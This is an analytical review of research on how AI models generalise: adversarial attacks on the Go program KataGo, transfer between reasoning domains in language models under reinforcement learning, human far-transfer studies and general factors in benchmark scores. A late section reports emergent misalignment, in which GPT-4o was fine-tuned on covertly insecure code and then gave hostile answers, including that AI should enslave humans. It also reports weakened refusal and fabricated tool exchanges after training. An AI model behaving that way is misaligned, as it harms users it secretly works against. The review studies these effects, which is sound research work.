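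In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent learned to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. This worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned the method and beat several such programs without a computer's help.

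An obvious explanation is that such rings seldom arise when a program plays against itself, because neither side has learned to exploit them. KataGo's developer therefore added such positions to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new version of the attack then beat a December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games. After the developer added more positions, another version of the attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 program, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The new attacks used rings with different shapes inside them, and human players find these rings easy to handle.

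KataGo had trained on rings before these later defeats, so a complete lack of examples cannot explain them. Its defence did not extend reliably to rings that looked somewhat different. The extra training helped, since the new attacks won less often than the original one had against an unprepared program. These defeats are also weak evidence of how KataGo plays against ordinary opponents. An opponent trained specifically to beat one player may find a weakness in almost anyone, though few strong human players would keep losing to the same trick.

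By contrast, CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on pairs of images and captions, kept its accuracy much better than earlier classifiers when the style or source of the images changed. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images, the use of captions and the training method as explanations for the large gains.

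The source of the images made the difference. Robustness changed substantially when the researchers switched from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to YFCC, a large collection of photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr. The most natural explanation is a difference in variety, although the two collections differ in other ways too. CLIP may therefore be more robust just because it saw a wider range of pictures, so its robustness is weak evidence that it had learned a more abstract idea of each object than earlier classifiers had.

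### A model trained on text from before 1931

The most direct test for language models is to leave a whole field out of the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. Electronic computers did not yet exist, so the model should have seen no computer programs.

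Researchers tested talkie and smaller models of the same kind on short programming problems in Python, a modern programming language. The prompt included a few Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than similar models trained on web text, but the larger ones did slightly better than the smaller ones. All their correct answers were either single-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to the examples.

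The best answer reversed a cipher. The prompt showed a function that shifts each letter five places forward, and the model copied it but changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which shifts each letter back. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but in 100 attempts a model that mostly copies the example could also make the right one-character change by luck. Comparing how often the model changed that character with how often it changed others would help to distinguish understanding from luck.

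A poor programming score could also mean the model is weak in general. To check this, the team trained a second model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie performed similarly to it on language and basic numeracy. Talkie did worse on knowledge, but removing questions about things unknown in 1930 closed about half the gap. Some of the remaining difference may come from errors in the scanned text. In a separate experiment, models learned only 30% as efficiently from raw machine transcriptions of old books as from human transcriptions.

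Some later material also got through the filters, since talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Any leaked programs would have raised its programming score, so they can't explain why the score is low, but they might explain some of the few successes. The results suggest that modern models get most of their programming ability from the programs in their training data, and that training on general text gives a model a little ability to learn programming from examples. Giving the same test to people who have never programmed would be useful, because they might also do poorly with only a handful of unexplained functions to learn from.

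### Whether narrow training and general ability are rivals

Narrow training and general ability are competing explanations for a particular good score, but an ability learned from training data can still be general. In the regression experiment, the model learned rules that were not in its training data, and it could do so only because it had trained on thousands of others. The taxi model trained on random walks likewise learned a map that nobody gave it.

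Varied training data helps only if it varies in relevant ways. The noisy taxi routes added millions of examples, but none in which the driver got lost. Training on millions of solar systems did not teach the orbit model to predict forces. When a developer says that a model trained on very diverse data, knowing what varied helps in choosing a test, because a test reveals more if it changes something that stayed the same in training.

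Two systems that fail a test equally badly can differ greatly in how close they are to passing it, and the amount of new data each needs to repair the failure is evidence of that difference. Zhao and colleagues' models needed very few examples of a new combination, which suggests that they already had most of what it required. KataGo kept losing to new kinds of ring after its developer had added two rounds of examples, so it probably lacked a general method for judging rings.

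None of these experiments shows how far the benefits of variety extend. The new rules, routes and photographs were of the same broad type as those in training, and talkie, which faced a different type of task, learned very little of it. A language model trained on mathematics, law and fiction has had far more varied training than any of the small models here, but these experiments don't show whether that lets it learn an unrelated subject. Experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in another, including those that use reinforcement learning, address this question more directly.

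## Does training in one domain improve performance in others?

Developers usually start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it further on particular tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply worked answers, often written by a stronger model, and train the base model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own attempts and a program checks each result, for example by comparing a number with the correct answer or running code. If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are right, training makes those 4 more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, because no attempt did better than the rest.

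When a model trained this way only on mathematics also improves at planning or logic, what carried over could be a skill or something much simpler, such as giving the answer in the form the test expects.

### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open-weight models that developers had tuned for reasoning. They divided the tests into mathematics, other reasoning (such as coding, science and planning) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. To measure transfer from mathematics to another group, they defined a Transferability Index:

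TI = 100 × ΔR(other group) / ΔR(mathematics)

The relative gain on a test is (new score − old score) / old score, and ΔR is the average of these gains over the tests in a group. The index is positive if the other group improved along with mathematics and negative if it got worse.

Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which often got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning. But the models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning for one copy and trained others on worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. The reinforcement learning copy had these scores.

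| Test | Group | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 3.28 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 9.3 | 38.0 | 3.09 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 0.45 |
| OlympiadBench | Mathematics | 27.9 | 33.8 | 0.21 |
| CoQA | Little reasoning | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.82 |
| MC-TACO | Little reasoning | 67.7 | 74.0 | 0.09 |
| IFEval | Little reasoning | 69.2 | 70.0 | 0.01 |
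| HaluEval | Little reasoning | 35.7 | 40.7 | 0.14 |

The average relative gain is 1.76 in mathematics and 0.52 on the other four tests, which gives an index of about 29. The index is −41 for the copy trained on long worked solutions.

The index depends heavily on tests with low starting scores. Most of the 29 comes from CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, where the base model began at 10%. Without CoQA, the index would be below 5. The index also becomes extreme when a model gains little in mathematics. A third copy, which learned from solutions without long reasoning, had a smaller average loss on the four tests than the copy with an index of −41 (45% against 65%), but its index was −250 because it gained much less in mathematics.

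The losses from fine-tuning may not reflect lost ability either. In HaluEval, the model must say whether an answer contains invented information, yes or no, so guessing should score about 50%. The copy with an index of −41 scored 2.3%. It probably gave its answers in a form the test didn't accept, rather than judging almost every case wrongly.

Better evidence supports the finding that reinforcement learning disturbs a model less than fine-tuning does. Huan and colleagues compared the words each trained copy produced with the words the base model ranked highest. When the task was to write a resignation email, the ranking changed for 14 tokens after reinforcement learning and for 158 after fine-tuning. Many of the 158 were words like "wait" and "alternatively", which are useful in a long mathematical argument but not in an email.

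### Which subjects gain from training elsewhere

Mathematics is an unusual subject for studying transfer because it improves most easily. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. The six domains were mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains, while performance in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after training on problems from the same domain.

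Cheng and colleagues suspect that the base models had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any further training could bring that knowledge out. This hypothesis fits the pattern, but it isn't based on a measurement of the original training data. Training in other domains readily improved scores on easy mathematics and code tests, but it improved scores on harder tests in the same subjects much less.

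In another experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest after training mainly on hard mathematics problems than after training on problems of mixed difficulty (21.7% versus 15.8%). But it scored lower on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks (73.1% versus 82.3%). Greater improvement in mathematics therefore does not guarantee more transfer to other domains.

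Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar imbalance in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They used 5,000 problems from each of four domains. In the logic problems, the solver has to work out which islanders are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The table shows the model's gain in each domain, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
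|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised the model's mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. These puzzles teach no algebra or geometry, so the model must have gained something less specific, and most of what it gained from the mathematics problems was probably not mathematical knowledge either. But training on mathematics raised the logic score only from 21% to 30%, while training on logic raised it to 98%.

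The science test was GPQA, whose questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, which suggests that many of its answers were unreadable or unfinished. After training on mathematics it reached 20%, still below chance, so the gain is hardly evidence that it had learned to reason about science.

Yang and colleagues also trained the model on two domains in succession. Training on mathematics and then science gave 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. The reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%, so the later mathematics training returned the model's science score to roughly chance. With three domains, training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave a logic score of 87.3%, while the reverse order gave only 63.8%, even though logic came last. Mixing all three gave 95.4%. These large effects come from one small model, and a different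 order might work better for another model.

### Games that help with algebra

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues' *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports transfer between domains that seem further apart. Reasoning Gym is a library of over 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers, so a model can be trained without repeating problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time. Training on games raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points, from 23.8% to 45.6%. Training on algorithms raised its algebra score by 29.1 points and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%.

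The score on problems based on ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, fell by 2.2 points after training on games and by 2.3 points after training on algebra.

Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that games teach the model to satisfy constraints, a skill that algebra also needs. But the model hardly learned to play. In a related experiment, training on some games raised its score on a game it had not practised from 0% to only 3.3%. It would be odd if a skill that barely helped with another game nearly doubled the score in algebra. Part of the reward was for correct formatting, so the model may instead have learned to set out its work and finish with a clear answer, which would raise its algebra score if it already knew some algebra.

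*EXECUTABLE COUNTERFACTUALS* (Vashishtha, Dai et al., 2025) provides a more convincing case. It uses problems with a hidden quantity. For example, suppose 12 trays of food at $10 each cost $135 in total because of an unmentioned delivery fee, and the solver must work out what 20 trays would have cost. The solver has to infer that the fee was $15, keep it fixed, and recalculate to get $215. The same kind of problem can be written as a short program with a hidden variable.

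Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters on programs built from simple if-else conditions. They tested the models on programs with other structures, such as loops, and on word problems about everyday purchases. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the kind of program used in training but lowered it on the new kinds. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on code to between 1.5 and 2 times the base model's and also improved performance on the word problems.

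The code and the stories about catering both require the same three steps in the same order. This makes transfer from one to the other easier to believe, but it also means the two domains are closer than they might seem.

### Did training add an ability or bring one out?

Researchers test the elicitation explanation by comparing a model's Pass@N before and after the extra training. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all the problems in a test. If p is the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

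Pass@1 can rise while Pass@N falls. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in half of its attempts and the second in one attempt out of 200. After training, it solves the first in 95% of its attempts but never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen from about 25% to 47.5%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

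In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given many. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably. *ProRL* (2025), by contrast, reports that longer training can produce solutions that the base model did not find even with extensive sampling, particularly on tasks where the base model did badly.

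Cheng and colleagues also trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter models on all six of their domains together, and both patterns appeared. On AIME 2024, the smaller model's advantage over its base disappeared at 64 attempts, while the larger model kept its advantage throughout. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house, both models solved problems that their base models did not. Two other 7-billion-parameter models, trained mainly on mathematics, scored 1% or less on these puzzles when partly correct answers earned credit, compared with 39% for the 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained on them. For these puzzles at least, training on the task itself seems to have added an ability that training on mathematics did not bring out.

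Pass@N has a serious weakness at large N, because a model can reach a correct answer without correct reasoning. On a question with four options, random guessing has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, yet 1,024 random guesses would still include the right one about 64% of the time. A base model's high Pass@1024 on such tests is therefore weak evidence that it could already solve the problems. Programming problems provide better evidence, since a program rarely passes a set of tests by luck.

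Experiments with flawed rewards give stronger evidence for elicitation. Cheng and colleagues report that other researchers substantially raised Qwen models' mathematics scores using rewards that were random or even known to be incorrect. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so it cannot have taught the models any mathematics. Another group got large gains by training on a single example. These methods worked much less well in other model families.

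This affects how to read most of the transfer results above, because the controlled experiments relied heavily on Qwen. If random rewards can improve a Qwen model's mathematics, an improvement after training on logic does not show that skill in logic carried over. A useful control would be to train on the logic problems with random rewards. If mathematics improved just as much, the improvement would not depend on correct reasoning about knights and knaves.

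The difference between model families also appears in Reasoning Gym. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Meta Llama model of the same size on their generated mathematics problems and tested both on the public MATH collection. Qwen's score rose by 9.7 points and Llama's by 1.1.

### Two models trained on the same problems

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley compared two model families by training Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. On eight of the 14, one model improved and the other got worse. The table gives some of the scores before and after training.

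| Test | What it covers | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse | Calling software in a set format | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
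| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Some of the eight reversals are tiny, such as a fall of 0.2 points for Qwen on a coding test. Family is also not the only difference between the two models. Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, and Gemma gained much less in mathematics. Even so, a skill that any model learns from mathematics problems should not raise one model's planning score by 12 points and lower the other's by 4.

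The Berkeley results also cast doubt on some of the transfer that Huan and colleagues reported, since both groups trained the same Qwen model on nearly the same problems. On ACPBench, Huan and colleagues recorded 10.7% before training and 65.4% after. The Berkeley researchers recorded almost the same final score, but their starting score was 54.3%. The difference in starting scores for the same model must come from how each group ran the test, so most of the gain Huan and colleagues recorded was probably not a gain in planning. On IFEval and HaluEval, the two groups' scores moved in opposite directions after training.

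To see how training changed the content of Qwen's answers, the Berkeley researchers collected 16 responses from before training and 16 from after it for each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. A language model described the main strategy of each response, then grouped the descriptions without information about which version of Qwen had produced each response. A second model checked the work. A strategy was the central idea of a solution, so searching through every case and deriving a formula counted as different strategies, but the same derivation in two notations counted as one.

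The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For example, one programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given number of positions apart in a list. Before training, Qwen used three strategies, and eight responses kept a sorted list and found the nearest values by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range where the answer could be. After training, all 16 responses used this strategy.

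Of the trained model's 3,840 responses, 487 (12.7%) used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. One question required a program that finds places where one piece of text occurs close to another. All 16 of the base model's responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used binary search.

This does not establish that training created new strategies. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 responses will use it. A second batch of 16 base responses would show how many "new" strategies turn up by chance. In the text-matching example, a change from none to 11 is unlikely to be chance, but the base model had already used binary search on the other question. Training seems to have extended that technique to a problem where the model had rarely or never used it.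 This is elicitation in one sense, but recognising where a known method applies is also a large part of general problem solving.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

To explain these results, Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley propose a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy z for a problem x, and then uses it to produce an answer y:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

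A model's chance of solving a problem is the chance that it picks a particular working strategy times the chance that it then carries that strategy out correctly, summed over all the strategies that work. Training can therefore change a model's score by changing how often it picks each strategy, without making it any better at carrying one out.

Suppose the model trains on just one problem. On a new problem x′, the probability of each strategy then changes in proportion to how it changed on the training problem:

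P_new(z | x′) ∝ P_old(z | x′) × [P_new(z | x) / P_old(z | x)]^c

The exponent c measures how much the model's internal representations of the two problems overlap. If c is zero, nothing carries over. With many training problems, there is one such factor for each.

An example with invented numbers shows how both transfer and forgetting can arise. Suppose a model can solve problems by deriving a formula or by searching through cases. Training on a mathematics problem doubles its probability of deriving, from 40% to 80%, and cuts its probability of searching to a third, from 60% to 20%. Before training, the model derived 30% of the time and searched 70% of the time on a new problem with c = 1. Multiplying these probabilities by the same factors gives weights of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.23. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new probabilities of 72% for deriving and 28% for searching.

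Now suppose the model carries out either strategy correctly nine times out of ten, both before and after training, so its abilities haven't changed. If the new problem needs a formula, the model's success rate still rises from 27% to 65%, which looks like transfer. If the problem needs a search, the success rate falls from 63% to 25%, which looks like forgetting.

Two models can also react to the same training in opposite ways, because they start out favoring different strategies and represent problems differently. The same account could also explain why fine-tuning does damage. Reinforcement learning rewards every strategy that leads to the right answer, so it keeps the ones that work in roughly their old proportions, whereas fine-tuning reinforces only the one in the worked solution. In the Berkeley experiments, fine-tuning Gemma on solutions written by a Qwen model lowered its scores on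 all 14 outside tests, while a Qwen model fine-tuned on the same solutions scored lower on ten and higher on four. The researchers suggest that the solutions were closer to what the Qwen model would have written itself.

Pass@N can rise or fall for the same reason. It falls when training removes the only strategy that works on some problems, because more attempts then don't help, and it rises when training makes a very rare strategy slightly more common, because many more problems can then be solved within 1,024 attempts. After Qwen trained on mathematics and code together, it solved 12 programming problems that the base model never solved in 1,024 attempts, but failed on 22 that the base model had solved. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in eight, but some of the individual changes are too large to be luck. For example, the base model solved a problem about summing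 differences in 375 of its 1,024 attempts, while the trained model never solved it because every program it wrote was too slow.

The mathematical model shows only that reweighting old strategies could produce all these effects. It assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it cannot represent the invention of a new one. It also assumes, when calculating the score on a new problem, that getting better at carrying out a strategy in training does not help elsewhere. These assumptions exclude the possibilities that proponents of skill transfer have in mind. The model would be more persuasive if the researchers first measured c and the strategy preferences, then predicted which tests would improve.

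### When conduct carries over

In one of the Berkeley examples, training on mathematics changed a habit rather than a problem-solving strategy. A prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, and the model was supposed to call a piece of software to get them. Before the training, Qwen made the right call. Afterwards, it made the same call but kept going, making up the rest of the exchange and repeating the call, so the test marked it wrong. Both Qwen and Gemma also became somewhat less accurate on two tests of refusing harmful requests, although none of the mathematics problems involved refusal.

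A more dramatic case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were clearly harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

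They also ran a version in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was the same, but the model did not become hostile, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. The change seems to have depended on the kind of assistant the examples implied, one that harms its user without saying so.

This is also a kind of cross-domain transfer, and it reached further than most of the reasoning gains described above. But the model acquired a tendency to act in a certain way, not a new competence. Such a tendency can appear in any conversation because it does not depend on the subject.

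Some of the useful transfer may also come from habits that apply in every subject, such as writing out each step, checking the result and stating a clear answer. These habits would raise a score where the model already had the knowledge but was failing to use it, and do little where the knowledge or the method was missing. That would account for the results in Qwen, where almost any training improved mathematics but the model learned to solve knights and knaves puzzles only when trained on them. One could test this by giving the base model a few examples of careful, well-formatted work on unrelated problems. If its mathematics score rose as much as it did after training on logic, the training had mainly changed its habits.

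## Do people transfer skills, and do correlated scores show a general ability?

People are the usual example of general intelligence, so any reliable sign of it should appear in them. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth asked whether improving one mental function improves others. According to their common-elements theory, practice in one domain helps in another to the extent that the two share features. If so, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare. Learning Spanish should help a student with Italian but not with geometry.

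### Chess, music and memory training

Chess players score about half a standard deviation (equivalent to 7 to 8 IQ points) above other people on tests of cognitive ability. Chess might make people more intelligent, or intelligent people might be more likely to take it up. Researchers can separate these explanations by teaching chess to some children and comparing them with others.

Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and exercises for working memory, which is the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. They looked for improvements in school subjects and in general cognitive skills, and expressed each effect in standard deviations:

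d = (mean of the trained group − mean of the control group) / standard deviation

An effect of 0.2 would be 3 points on an IQ test. The effect's apparent size depended on what the control group did. A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one takes up a different new activity. Children may do better on a test just because they are excited by something new or expect to improve, and only an active control group accounts for that.

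| Training | All studies | Passive controls | Active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not reported | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

*Your move* bases its chess figure on 24 studies and 2,788 young people who had lessons, but only one study had an active control group, so we can conclude little from it. The memory exercises improved children's performance on other memory tasks, by 0.44 against active controls and 0.46 against passive ones, but they helped only with tasks close to the ones the children had practised.

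Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, describe a larger analysis that adds video games and exercise games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 across all studies. It fell to 0.00 when they included only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to get published more often.

Other researchers dispute this. Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some studies more than once and combined near and far transfer. Green and colleagues, a group of 48 researchers in the field, argue that kinds of training differ and need to be judged separately. Gobet and Sala answer that if some kinds worked and others did not, the results would vary more than chance would explain, and they found no such variation. Their answer is strong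 for memory training, where they had 70 samples with active controls, but weaker for chess, where they had three.

### Gains from schooling

School provides better evidence that learning can improve performance on tests of general ability. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. The date of the change in each area was essentially random, so researchers could compare young men who had to stay in school longer with others who could leave earlier. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that each extra year of school added an estimated 3.7 IQ points in a sample of over 100,000 men tested for military service at 19.

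*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets on schooling, with over 600,000 participants, and found gains of about 1 to 5 IQ points per year. The gain was 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for a year of higher education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions the higher education figure. People are not randomly assigned to university, so researchers have to adjust for earlier test scores. Those scores measure ability imperfectly, so students who went to university may already have been somewhat more able than others with the same score.

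The gains from basic schooling are harder to dismiss, but they don't contradict the common-elements theory, because school teaches vocabulary, arithmetic and the habit of answering questions on paper, all of which help on an IQ test. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that knowledge from school may improve people's strategies for remembering and reasoning, and that years of demanding work may also improve memory and reasoning themselves. Either could produce a higher total score. School lasts much longer than a typical training programme and covers many more subjects, so the failure of memory exercises doesn't show that a broad education would fail too.

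### What weak transfer implies

The experiments tested whether learning chess or music raises children's general ability, not how much of it they already had, so weak far transfer does not count against people's general intelligence. The same reasoning applies to a language model that improves only in the subject it trained on. Suppose a generally capable system shows no far transfer in 90% of such experiments and a narrow one in 99% (invented figures). Finding no transfer then favours narrowness by only 1.1 to 1. Training the model in a subject where it did not improve, and measuring how quickly it learns, would be a more useful test of whether it is general.

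Strong transfer can also mislead. The small Qwen model improved so much in mathematics after training on knights and knaves puzzles probably because the training brought out mathematics it already had. A child who has never learned algebra would gain little from such puzzles, but that does not make the model more general than the child.

### Why people's test scores correlate

Training in one skill rarely improves unrelated ones, but people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as Charles Spearman observed in 1904. This pattern of positive correlations between all the tests in a battery is called the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2024) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that the average correlation between a wide range of human tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

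Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, lies behind the correlations. One way to estimate such a factor is to find the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. If there are K tests and every pair correlates at r, its share of the variance is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.45, the share is about 50%, close to what psychologists usually find. It would be 10% if the tests were unrelated. The share is therefore mostly another way of stating the average correlation and doesn't show what causes the correlation.

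David Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that produces the pattern. Spearman thought of this capacity as mental energy, while Arthur Jensen thought of it as the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. At least three theories explain the pattern without assuming a single capacity.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and scores correlate because the samples overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 processes, each varying independently from person to person, and each test uses a random 500 of them with equal weight. Two tests will share about 250, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. That is about the correlation found in people, although no single process affects every test. The numbers are invented, and a different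 overlap would give a different correlation.

According to mutualism, proposed by van der Maas and colleagues in 2006, developing one ability helps develop others. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary reads more easily, and reading expands the child's vocabulary. Abilities that began independently would therefore become correlated as children grow up. Process overlap theory, proposed by Kovacs and Conway in 2016, holds that different tests use overlapping sets of processes. If many tests require sustained attention, someone who is bad at sustaining it will lose marks on all of them, even if the other abilities the tests require are unrelated.

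Independently developed batteries of different tests give g factors that correlate above 0.95. Supporters of a single ability cite this as evidence, but Thomson's theory also predicts it, because any two large batteries would draw on most of the same processes.

The transfer studies are relevant here but not decisive. Mutualism holds that abilities help one another develop, so improving one should eventually improve others. The failure of memory training is some evidence against this, though mutualists can answer that the training was too short and that schooling does raise scores. If there is instead a single ability that practice cannot change, the failure of memory training is easy to explain, but the gains from schooling are harder to explain.

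### General factors in language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a positive manifold in language models, treating each model as a psychologist would treat a person. They started with the scores of 3,862 models on a public site run by Hugging Face. Many were slight variants, so they removed models with similar patterns of scores, and then those with similar names and the same number of parameters. This left 591 models. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge.

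Ilić and Gignac found that models' scores on different tests were positively correlated (a positive manifold) and that there was a strong general factor. Krakauer reports that this factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on it, with diminishing returns. But they left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or only achievement (what the models had already learned). Some of the 591 models may have been built from the same base model, so there were probably fewer than 591 independent cases.

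A general factor describes how models in a group differ from one another, so it can appear even when none of them is generally capable. If a hundred models could only recite answers and differed only in how much of the web they had stored, those that had stored more would do better on every public test, and factor analysis would produce a strong general factor.

Krakauer used far fewer models but followed them over time. Nineteen had scores on all five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. The 90% and 66% figures are not directly comparable because the two studies used different methods and numbers of tests. Even if the tests were unrelated, the first component would account for at least 20% of the variance with five tests and at least 8% with twelve.

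He then left out GPQA Diamond and analysed models from each period separately.

| Release period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began with models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. Krakauer suggests that general ability was becoming less dominant as developers specialised their models, but four models are too few to show this. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024 to remove any real relationship, the first component reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. Chance would produce a share that high more often with four models. His statistical test also did not confirm a second factor in any of the larger groups, and he could not apply it to the group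 of four.

The earlier decline has better support. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Specialisation could explain this, but so could the tests becoming too easy for the models. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, luck accounts for more of the remaining differences between them, so correlations fall even if general ability matters as much as before.

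Krakauer also argues that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, because seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively once he removes the general factor. Removing the factor would produce much of this pattern by itself. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. The remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53) are more informative. Hard reasoning problems may have something in common that routine arithmetic and simple programming do not, although this evidence comes from only 19 models.

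### Release dates, shared data and tuning

The same models can do well on different tests for reasons that have little to do with a general ability. The simplest reason is that newer models are better at almost everything. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each of Krakauer's five benchmarks. If it accounted for 60% of the variance on two benchmarks, that alone would make their scores correlate at 0.6.

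Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Release date therefore explains some of the general factor but apparently not most of it. Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size and training budget, which could raise or lower all their scores together.

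Models also learn from overlapping collections of web text. A model trained on more of this text, or on a cleaner selection of it, may know more about law, chemistry and programming at once, as the coverage explanation would suggest. Developers also know which benchmarks others will use to judge their models, and they can train for all of them, which could also make the scores correlate.

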